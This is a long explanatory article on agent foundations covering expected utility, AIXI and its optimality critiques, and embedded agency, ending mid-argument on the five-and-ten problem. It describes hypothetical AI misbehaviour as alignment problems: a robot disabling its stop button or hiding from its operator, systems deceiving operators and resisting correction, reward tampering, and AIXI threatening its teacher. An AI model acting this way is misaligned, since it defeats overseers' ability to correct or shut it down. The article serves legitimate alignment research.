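# The Three Aims of Agent Foundations: Ideal Agents, What Counts as an Agent, and Agents Safe by Design

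## What are the three aims, and where does the division come from?

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of agents. Provisionally, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in a way we can describe as pursuing a goal. A person and a chess program are agents, and perhaps a bacterium is too. Most people in the field work on it to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. They borrow from decision theory, logic, probability and the theory of computation, and produce definitions and theorems far more often than experiments. The name comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, who set out a programme for such work in 2014.

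Researchers in agent foundations pursue three aims. Some want to know what an ideal agent would do. Others want to know which systems are agents. A third group tries to design agents whose safety or limits they can demonstrate before switching the agents on.

### One robot, three questions

A robot carries parcels across a university campus. Its observations are its camera images and position readings, and its actions are steering, braking and ringing a doorbell. Its policy is the rule that picks its next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. Its environment is everything outside it that its actions affect or its observations come from, including pavements, cyclists, rain, and the operator with a stop button.

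Judging one policy better than another requires a standard. The usual one starts from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a parcel delivered on time has utility 10, a late parcel 4, and a lost parcel 0. The robot can cut across a building site, with an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of getting stuck for good and losing the parcel. Or it can take the road, with a 50% chance of arriving on time and a 50% chance of arriving late. The expected utility of a choice is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Crossing the site has expected utility 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and taking the road has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so crossing the site is better by this standard.

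The size of the numbers matters, not only their order. If a late parcel counts 8 instead of 4, the robot still ranks on time above late and late above lost, but the road now comes to 9 and beats the site. Arbital's *Standard agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, makes the general point that preferences have to be quantitative because a bare ranking cannot be combined with probabilities.

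By this standard, the robot should follow the policy with the highest expected utility. This presupposes the right probabilities, a complete list of options and unlimited time for the arithmetic, and the robot has none of these. *Ideal agent*, a page by the research group Dovetail, treats ideal behaviour as fairly easy to define and then lists several rival ideals: the best agent that a computer could run, the best agent that can finish its calculations in reasonable time, and the best agent given a simplified picture of the world. On this view, there will be no single ideal agent, and part of the work is finding out which ideals are worth studying.

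The last three paragraphs described the robot in terms of goals and utilities without examining its software, so they don't settle whether it is an agent. The software might weigh up routes much as described, or it might follow a fixed list of turns that an engineer typed in. As long as nobody moved the building site, the description would fit equally well either way. Such descriptions are easy to give. Wooldridge and Jennings point out in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* that if an agent is anything that acts on its own and does well by some measure, then a transistor qualifies. Most people want a definition that includes at least some robots but excludes transistors.

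The remaining question is whether anyone can build the robot so that it lets people stop it. Suppose the operator presses the button on one trip in ten, and a stopped robot delivers nothing. The expected utility of crossing the site falls from 8 to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. A robot that chooses by expected utility alone will then disable the button, or stay out of the operator's sight, whenever doing so reduces its expected utility by less than 0.8. This incentive follows from the value of delivering parcels, even if nobody programmed the robot to dislike buttons. Giving the outcome of being stopped a utility of 9 doesn't help either, because the robot then does best by alarming the operator into pressing the button. A cautious designer would want an argument, before the robot leaves the workshop, that it will neither avoid being stopped nor provoke the operator into stopping it.

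### The agenda of 2014

Researchers were dividing up the study of agents before the alignment field existed. In their 1990s survey, Wooldridge and Jennings sorted the subject into theories, architectures and languages. Theorists ask what agents are and how to reason formally about their properties. People who work on architectures ask how to build a system with those properties, and people who work on languages ask how to program one. One of the three aims, working out which systems are agents, continues the theorists' question about what agents are. The stop button has no separate heading in this scheme, where an architecture succeeds if it meets whatever specification the theorists give. Languages for programming agents have no counterpart among the three aims.

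The heading for the stop button comes from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the MIRI programme already mentioned, republished as a book chapter in 2017. Soares and Fallenstein observe that more resources help with nearly any goal, so a system much more intelligent than people would, by default, have reasons to take resources people are using, deceive its operators and resist correction. They divide the response into three parts: highly reliable agent designs, error-tolerant agent designs and value specification.

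Highly reliable agent designs take up the most space. The task is to find a design that dependably pursues some set of objectives, even in situations its programmers did not foresee. Testing alone will not establish that a design is this reliable, and Soares and Fallenstein illustrate why with a 2002 experiment. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, to produce an oscillator. It found a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this possibility.

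What Soares and Fallenstein want in addition to tests is an exact statement of the problem that the system is supposed to solve. Their model is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play it, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, yet it would be hard to justify trusting a practical shortcut without that idea in hand. Nobody had a comparable account of acting well in the world, and Soares and Fallenstein name four places where it is missing:

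- *Realistic world-models*: how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself. (A world-model is an agent's account of how its environment works and how its actions change it.)
- *Decision theory*: how to say what would happen if the agent did something that, as a matter of fact, it is not going to do.
- *Logical uncertainty*: how to reason well when the facts are all on the table but working out their consequences takes too long.
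- *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge: how an agent can have grounds to trust a successor more intelligent than itself, whose choices it cannot work out in advance.

Error-tolerant designs are meant to let programmers correct their mistakes, on the assumption that they have made one somewhere. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent corrigible if it reasons as though it might be flawed and so does not obstruct correction. Simply penalising deception looks hopeless to them, because the agent would then have a reason to find ways of misleading people that fall outside the official definition of deception. They suggest starting with small problems such as the shutdown problem, a general form of the robot's button example. The task is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when told to and tries neither to cause nor to prevent the order. They also raise the idea of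 an agent that has only small effects on the world. The evolved radio illustrates a difficulty with this idea, since it is unclear how to tell a machine to use only its own hardware when that hardware can be an antenna.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey from outside MIRI, phrases these two parts as questions. How can people make an agent that keeps pursuing the goals they gave it? And if they got something wrong, will the agent cooperate while they fix it?

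Value specification concerns which goals to give a system. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects in order to cure cancer. Even if the system were clever enough to understand what its designers meant, it might not act accordingly, just as people understand what natural selection "intended" sex for and still use contraception. Writing out human intentions in full is not feasible either, so Soares and Fallenstein turn to systems that learn values from examples. But a system trained on scenes of happy people might conclude that it should manufacture puppets that look happy.

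This part of the agenda is separate from the three aims, because a researcher can work on all three without deciding what anyone ought to want. A theory of ideal action takes the utility function as an input. It returns the building site if the function uses 4 for a late parcel and the road if it uses 8, but it can't determine which number is right. A test for agency should identify an agent with vile goals as readily as one with kind goals. A proof that the robot accepts the stop button is most useful when somebody got the robot's goals wrong. Soares and Fallenstein make the same distinction when they describe reliable design as the search for something that can be aligned with at least *some* end goal, and leave the choice of goal for later.

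The line blurs in one place. A machine that is to learn its operators' values must treat the operators as having values, and must find those values in human beings, who have no explicit utility function. That is a question about an existing agent, and the 2014 agenda doesn't take up such questions for their own sake. It covers ideal agents and correctable agents but has no section on how to tell whether a given thing is an agent, probably because Soares and Fallenstein were thinking as designers, who already know what they are building.

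### Who drew which part of the division

The next distinction came from that gap. *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives two reasons why someone worried about AI would want a theory of agency. One is to design an artificial agent that does well in a very wide range of environments and keeps its goals while it modifies itself. The other is to describe agents that already exist, especially humans. Such a theory would explain how a thing made of atoms can want something, and how to infer what it wants from physical measurements. Wentworth had the impression that most people at MIRI had design in mind. He had come to the subject wanting to describe organisms, neural networks and markets as agents, and he suspected that this difference caused many of his disagreements with MIRI researchers.

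MacDermott (2023), in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, called the two sides normative and descriptive, the names many people now use. His typical example of normative work is Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), the successor to MIRI's 2014 agenda. *Embedded Agency* starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that has unlimited computing power and is outside the environment it acts on. MacDermott sums up the normative branch as a search for a version of AIXI that is part of its environment. Descriptive work, at its most ambitious, would let a researcher take the weights of a neural network, or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel, and determine what goals and world-model it has, if any.

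According to MacDermott, most of the problems come in pairs, one normative and one descriptive. For example, a normative researcher asks which consequences of its choices an agent should care about, while a descriptive researcher has to ask what counts as a choice or an observation in a piece of matter. One descriptive problem, finding out which parts of the world contain agents, has no normative counterpart.

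Neither Wentworth nor MacDermott treats safety by design as a separate branch. Wentworth includes the problem of trustworthy successors under design in general, and MacDermott mentions corrigibility once, as something that descriptive work might show to be real or not. *Agency from a causal perspective*, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues wrote for a research group that studies agents using cause-and-effect diagrams, does include safety by design. It lists benefits of understanding agency, including judging whether a model is dangerously agentic and designing systems that are either not agents or are safe agents, but the list leaves out the ideal agent.

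All three aims appear together in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (Altair, 2023), though only in one sentence of a footnote. Altair, then an independent researcher, hopes for a mathematics that would do for agents what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies. The footnote lists what different people want from it: to understand what an ideal agent should do, to characterise which systems are agents, or to design agents that are safe or limited in principle. Altair's own research problems come mostly from the last two aims, and he leaves decision theory to MIRI. He wants a way to tell whether a trained system contains an optimiser, meaning something that steers the world towards a small set of states, and he asks whether a powerful optimiser can have inherently limited reach.

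The threefold division fits the work better than the twofold one, although a footnote is weak support for a taxonomy and the three groups are not schools that researchers belong to. A proof that some robot will accept its stop button does not describe anything that exists. It also does not show how an ideal courier behaves, since the button interferes with maximizing the courier's own utility function.

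Like the division, the name "agent foundations" is unsettled. At its narrowest, it means the 2014 agenda, or that agenda together with *Embedded Agency*. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, discuss roughly the same body of work under the name of its largest part. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) defines the field more broadly, as the attempt to make concepts such as intelligence, agency and optimisation rigorous, and classifies all of it as safety by design. Some practitioners don't describe their work that way. Altair says that he is not aiming at provably safe AI and uses proofs to understand how systems behave. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* contains a similar disclaimer, although the group hopes to learn how safe a system is from how closely its structure resembles an ideal agent's and from whether its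 optimising stays within a limited domain. The similar phrase "agency foundations" can mean something different. LessWrong's *Agency Foundations*, a topic page on the forum where much of this research appears, gives considerable attention to people's control over their world and how AI systems may increase or reduce it.

### What a result looks like

The aims differ most clearly in the kind of statement that would count as success, which Wentworth considers the central difference between the two camps. A designer needs an existence proof, which means finding one design that has a given list of desirable properties. Someone who describes existing agents needs to show that any system with certain properties must also have some further property or form.

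Rice and Manheim express a related distinction in symbols, which they credit to Demski. Let P(x) mean that we can understand and predict, to our satisfaction, how the advanced AI system x will act. Building an agent from the ground up requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one x, written ∃x P(x). Coping with whatever systems other people build requires a theory that makes P(x) true for every x, written ∀x P(x). On their account, the second task is a much harder version of the first.

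MacDermott disagreed in the comments under his post. He argued that building a perfect chess algorithm is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary algorithm plays chess, and that someone could attempt the summary without knowing the rules. He seems to be right. Proving a property of all systems is harder than proving a property of one only if the property is the same, and in practice it is not. Designers try to prove a strong property of one system, while people describing agents try to prove a modest property of many. The three aims are easier to compare if each has its own formula.

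**Ideal agents.** Let V(π) be the score of a policy π by the chosen standard, for instance its expected utility. Researchers want to show that some policy π\* satisfies V(π\*) ≥ V(π) for every policy π. For the campus robot, π\* would be a way of delivering parcels that scores at least as well as any other. The result doesn't depend on whether any actual robot follows π\*. Optimality is often too strong a requirement, so researchers settle for a design that provably has a list of good properties.

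Claims about **existing agents** have the form "for every system x in some class, if x behaves in manner B, then x has feature F." For example, one might claim that every robot that keeps delivering when the paths change must contain something like a map. A test for agency is similarly general, since one procedure must give the right verdict for every system in the class. A single robot that copes without a map would refute the first claim, and a single wrong verdict would refute the claim that the test works.

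**Agents safe by design.** There is a policy π such that, in every environment e of a stated class, π stays within the limit L and still does useful work. "Every" ranges over the situations that one agent might meet, so a proof about this robot doesn't cover another manufacturer's robot or a campus outside the stated class. Without the requirement to do useful work, a robot with a flat battery would meet the condition by doing nothing.

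These differences affect how people work. Wentworth notes that a designer can pursue the strongest properties available, even if most agents lack them, whereas someone describing agents wants to cover the widest possible class and has to accept properties weak enough to be realistic. A failed design proves little, since the next one may succeed. Ruling out every design requires an impossibility theorem, a proof that no policy has all the listed properties, which is again a statement about every member of a class.

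Wentworth's own example is logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. He counts it as a major step forward for design because it shows that a reasoner with finite resources can end up with sane beliefs about logic. It is close to useless as a description of existing agents, because bacteria and cats probably have no logical inductor inside them, and he thinks the same is true of humans, though that is more debatable. This is not a flaw in the theorem, which was never meant to describe existing agents. A law that held for everything that swims towards sugar would cover bacteria but would give very little help to someone trying to build a machine that reasons about unproved theorems.

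## What would an ideal agent do?

The campus robot compared its routes by expected utility, but it could have used another standard. A robot that cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would take the road, where the parcel can be late but not lost. The main argument for expected utility is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

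### Four axioms and a money pump

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, so both of the robot's routes are lotteries. The theorem concerns preferences that meet four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
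- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever C is.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are the agent's utilities. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but the preferences determine everything else about them.

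We can derive the robot's utilities from its preferences. We assign 0 to a lost parcel and 10 to a parcel that arrives on time. By continuity, the robot finds a certain late delivery exactly as good as some gamble between on time and lost. If that gamble has a 40% chance of on time, a late delivery gets 4. By independence, we can replace "late" with this gamble wherever it occurs. The road, with a 50% chance of on time and a 50% chance of late, becomes a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% chance of on time and a 30% chance of lost. The building site is better because it offers an 80% chance of on time and a 20% chance of lost. Multiplying the chances of on time by ten gives the earlier expected utilities of 7 and 8. The general proof reduces every lottery to a chance of the best outcome in the same way.

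The standard argument for obeying the transitivity axiom is the money pump. Suppose a courier prefers a van to a bicycle, a bicycle to a scooter, and a scooter to a van. She owns the scooter, has £30, and will pay £1 for any swap to something she prefers. A dealer sells her the bicycle for the scooter and £1, then the van for the bicycle and £1, then the scooter for the van and £1. She now has the scooter again, but only £27. After ten rounds she has the scooter and no money, even though she preferred what she received in each of the thirty trades to what she gave up.

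This is a coherence argument: it tries to show that an agent whose preferences violate certain axioms does worse by its own standards. However, a courier who foresees all the trades can avoid the loss by refusing the first one. More elaborate pumps can exploit farsighted couriers, but they require stronger assumptions about how the courier plans. This pump also doesn't support completeness or independence, which need separate arguments.

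The theorem is also narrow in scope. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* describes it as purely behavioural, and as covering separate choices rather than behaviour over time. An agent can satisfy the axioms without storing a utility function, and whether capable systems really come to maximise utility is a separate question for later. A more urgent problem for the robot is that the theorem takes the probabilities as given, while on an unfamiliar campus the robot isn't given a figure like 80%.

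### Building AIXI

Decision theory already covered choice when the true probabilities are known, and Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction covered prediction when they are not. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000), Marcus Hutter combined the two to cover choice when the probabilities are unknown. The result is AIXI, the perfect learner that *Embedded Agency* takes as its starting point.

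AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time.

Since AIXI doesn't know its environment, it starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a weight. Under Solomonoff's rule, a program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates it with an intelligence test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Solomonoff's rule keeps both hypotheses and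 gives the longer one much less weight.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes how a reasoner that only predicts can then learn by elimination. After each observation, the reasoner rules out every program that would have produced something different, and it predicts the next observation using the weights of the programs that remain. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever those are computable.

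AIXI adds planning. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. Here the square brackets after each operator show what it ranges over:

aₖ = arg max [aₖ] Σ [oₖrₖ] … max [aₘ] Σ [oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ [q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ] 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from the right.

- q is a program, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
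- a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards. The small k marks the current cycle and m the last cycle of the agent's life.
- The condition after the colon picks out the programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Everything before cycle k has already happened, so programs that get the past wrong drop out. This is the learning step.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
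- Each Σ over an observation and reward adds up the things AIXI might see in that cycle, weighted by the programs that predict them.
- Each max picks the best action for a later cycle, and arg max at the front returns the best action for this one.

For example, suppose only two environments remain, and the program for the second is two bits longer. The second environment then has a quarter of the first's weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 once scaled to add up to 1. The agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while going right gives 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for right, so the agent goes left.

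Now suppose the agent sees a sign light up before it chooses. The sign lights up 10% of the time in the first environment and 40% of the time in the second. (AIXI can handle this randomness by treating a noisy environment as a mixture of deterministic ones.) Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of the sign lighting up there. That gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the two environments are now equally likely. Left is worth 0.5 and right is worth 1.5, so the agent goes right.

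Because the formula alternates max and Σ, AIXI can plan to look first and decide afterwards. Suppose waiting for the sign doesn't reduce the reward. With 16% probability the sign lights up and the agent goes right, for an expected reward of 1.5. Otherwise it goes left, for an expected reward of about 0.86. Waiting therefore has an expected reward of about 0.96, compared with 0.8 for going left at once. AIXI gathers information whenever it expects doing so to increase its reward, even though nobody programmed it to be curious.

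### A score for every agent

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, claimed strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Such a claim needs a measure of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter supplied one in 2007. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as

Υ(π) = Σ [μ ∈ E] 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

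Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. An agent's score Υ is thus its average performance across these environments, with simpler ones given more weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher.

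AIXI has the highest possible score. This is not very surprising, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations.

The measure also favours good bets over good results. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one by one, asking "Yes or No?" The player wins each note only by answering yes. After a dozen rounds, a sensible player says yes every time. But the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

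### Is AIXI optimal?

Anyone can rig a game like this to favour any policy, however foolish. Hutter, who proposed AIXI, showed in a paper with Jan Leike that the optimality claims for AIXI are vulnerable to such rigging.

An early claim about AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is true, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal once the class includes all computable environments. For example, if a rival policy beats driving in circles in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. Another environment leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent drives in circles and 0 forever otherwise. A short program can simulate this environment, so it is in the class, and the rival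 does worse there. The same argument applies to any policy and any rival.

The claim about the top score is not much stronger, because program lengths depend on the programming language, here the universal machine U. Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky choice of U can fix AIXI's behaviour almost completely. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, U can be chosen so that most of the weight falls on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives it 0 reward forever once it deviates. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because AIXI keeps following the policy to avoid the risk of getting 0 reward forever.

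In their construction, the agent obeys as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from obeying. If ε is 0.1, on a scale where rewards average between 0 and 1, the hellish environment has about 91% of the weight and ordinary environments share the other 9%. Moving can then earn at most 0.09 on average, so an agent that expects 0.2 from sitting still will sit still. While it does, the hellish environment and the ordinary ones predict the same observations, so experience never changes their weights. In a guessing game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI can get stuck predicting only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

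A reasoner that only predicts does not have this problem. Unlike an agent, which sees only the consequences of its own actions, it sees the same data whatever it predicts, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score close to the minimum on a Legg–Hutter measure built on another, while an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum on a suitably chosen measure. In 2012, Hutter called AIXI complete, unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of starting probabilities open. The 2015 result makes that contrast hard to maintain, because choosing the machine amounts to choosing the starting probabilities. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that none of its remaining optimality results is both non-trivial and independent of the machine.

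One could defend AIXI by requiring a natural machine, on the grounds that no one would build it on a rigged one, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter are sympathetic to this defence and suggest treating the machines in their proofs as examples of what to exclude. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by the length of the programs they need to simulate one another, and found that the ranking he needed does not exist. Requiring a short translation to some reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. It may not exclude much either, since translating the dogmatic machine takes little more than a description of its dogma, and a dogma such as "do nothing" has a short description.

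AIXI also keeps the guarantee that it will learn to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will bring. But this guarantee doesn't cover actions it never tries, which are the ones a dogmatic agent gets wrong.

Another option is to change the agent. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds exploration to the same Bayesian core, and its average performance approaches the best achievable in every computable environment, whichever machine its designer chose. But to explore, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard is also strange, because an agent can meet it by falling into a pit and then performing as well as is possible from the bottom.

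These replies don't restore the original claim, but AIXI still does as well as possible in expectation, judged by the weights it started with, and that is useful as a definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence, which is correct once someone has chosen the machine. But the robot on the unfamiliar campus faces much the same gap that von Neumann and Morgenstern left, because its probabilities depend on the choice of machine, which the theory cannot settle. Some critics reject the simplicity weighting outright. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports scoring performance across many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them by simplicity.

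### An agent that nobody can run

Even if we agreed on a machine, no computer could run AIXI. To find the programs that match its history, AIXI would have to determine whether a program that has produced no output for a while will ever produce more, which no algorithm can do in general. Hutter describes AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but it would have no general way of telling when this had happened.

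Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each t steps per cycle. Hutter puts its computing time at the order of t × 2^l. With programs of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, 2^l is already more than 10³⁰. Bad priors affect this version too, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one that stops AIXItl from taking any action. Rougher approximations can be run, and by 2012 one had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But *From AGI to ASI* still judges such algorithms impractical, because brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains.

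AIXI can't be run, but this matters less for a definition than for a design. Nobody can search the whole chess tree either, and Shannon's description of that search was still useful. The comparison is limited, because a large enough computer could search the chess tree, but no computer of any size could run AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also points out that AIXI's hypotheses don't include a world that contains an AIXI. This is one of several failures that come from an agent being part of the world.

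### Rewards and diamonds

The last problem would remain even if AIXI could be computed and U were chosen perfectly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assign utilities to outcomes, such as a parcel arriving on time. AIXI's formula includes only observations and rewards, not outcomes of this kind, and the reward is part of what AIXI observes.

Suppose the campus robot is rewarded when a scanner reads the barcode of a delivered parcel. If printing a copy of the barcode and holding it under the scanner brings more reward than delivering parcels in the rain, an AIXI robot will print the copy. It isn't mistaken about the world, and may know that the parcels are still in its hold. Soares gives the example of an agent that is rewarded when its camera shows smiling people. It would probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stayed there. Punishing such tricks would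 only teach a capable agent to behave well until it could take control of the reward permanently.

Hutter was less worried about one version of this. In 2012 he compared tampering with one's own reward to taking drugs, and thought AIXI would probably refrain because the habit would kill it and end its future reward. That seems right for an agent that tampers recklessly, but Soares's agent guards its photograph and stays alive. Hutter himself expected that AIXI might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Nobody can run AIXI to test this, but its formula supports Soares, because AIXI tampers whenever it has learned that tampering brings more total reward than honest work.

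Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a better score has to depend on what happens in the world rather than on what the agent observes. To see what this would take, they choose a very concrete goal, the amount of diamond in the environment after the agent has acted. Soares makes this goal exact by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms and summing the count over time. An agent with this goal gains nothing by fooling a diamond detector, because a false reading creates no diamond.

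The difficulty is to apply the goal to AIXI's hypotheses. Each of these is a program, and a program can simulate a world in any way that works. It doesn't come with a label on the part that represents carbon. Soares and Fallenstein call the task of finding the things we care about inside such a model *ontology identification*. (An ontology is a list of the kinds of things that a theory treats as real.)

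One way around the difficulty is to restrict the agent's hypotheses. The Alignment Forum's entry on *ontology identification* describes a variant called AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulations of universes made of classical atoms and has a fixed rule for predicting webcam data from the simulated light that hits the webcam. Counting diamond is then easy, because every hypothesis describes the world in terms of atoms. But the designer has to choose the physics in advance, and a designer in 1900 would have chosen wrongly. If the agent can revise its physics, it has to work out what corresponds to atoms in each new theory. Soares expects any accurate model of a world with diamonds in it to contain something that roughly does. In a quantum model, the correspondence may be convoluted and full of borderline cases, and he had no reliable method for finding it.

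## What changes when the agent is part of the world it reasons about?

AIXI interacts with its environment much like a person playing a video game, who is outside the game, sees it only on the screen and changes it only through the controller. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, calls such a player Alexei. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because nothing in the game can alter or copy him. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who lives in the real world. She is made of the same material as her surroundings and is smaller than the world she has to understand, which includes her own choices.

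Like Emmy, the campus robot is part of the world it reasons about. Rain can get into its processor, and the university may buy a second robot with the same software. Its memory is also part of the campus, so it cannot hold a complete description of the campus. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent embedded, and they sort the problems it faces into four groups. Decision theory is about how an agent can compare actions when its own choice is one more fact about the world. Embedded world-models are models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Robust delegation is the problem of building a more capable successor, or becoming one, without losing the original goal. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole.

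### A game against a copy

Suppose the university does buy the second robot, and the two play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates or defects without seeing what the other does. The table gives the first robot's payoffs, and the second robot's are symmetric.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Robot defects** | 5 | 1 |

Two runs of one program on the same input give the same output, so the robot and its copy must make the same move. Only the top-left and bottom-right cells can occur, and the robot gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. If the robot instead holds the copy's move fixed, it compares numbers within a column. Defecting scores higher in both columns, by 5 to 3 and by 1 to 0, so the robot concludes that it should defect whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, and each robot ends up with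 1.

Philosophers have a theory for each verdict. In causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it causes. The robot's move doesn't cause the copy's move, so the robot treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by the outcome it would expect if it learned it had taken that action. If the robot cooperates, the copy is cooperating too, so the robot cooperates. The same theory also covers imperfect copies. If the other program makes the same move as the robot with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p, so the robot should cooperate whenever p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

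Evidential reasoning earns more in this game, but it may count too many correlations. Demski and Garrabrant mention someone who carries an umbrella in order to make it rain. Umbrellas and rain go together, so a farmer in a drought might seem to have a reason to carry one. A defender can reply that the farmer knows why she picked up the umbrella, so she learns nothing new about the weather from doing it. Still, a better theory would explain why the link with the copy matters and the link with the rain doesn't.

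One popular explanation is that the robot and its copy carry out the same computation, so both must produce the same output. On this view, the robot should ask what would happen if its program output "defect". If the program in fact outputs "cooperate", the robot is asking what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. Such suppositions are called logical counterfactuals, and there is no accepted theory of them.

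### Why an agent might take five dollars instead of ten

The difficulty appears even when an agent that wants only money chooses between $5 and $10, with no opponent. If the agent knows its own program, it may be able to work out that it will take the $10. It then can't calculate its expected payoff given that it takes the $5, because that requires dividing by the probability of taking the $5, which is zero.

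Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities. It searches at length for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though this rule seems foolproof.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), and write □P for the statement that PA proves P. Löb's theorem is:

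If PA proves "□P → P", then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if P is provable in PA, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove.

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. The agent eventually finds the proof, and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets 5.
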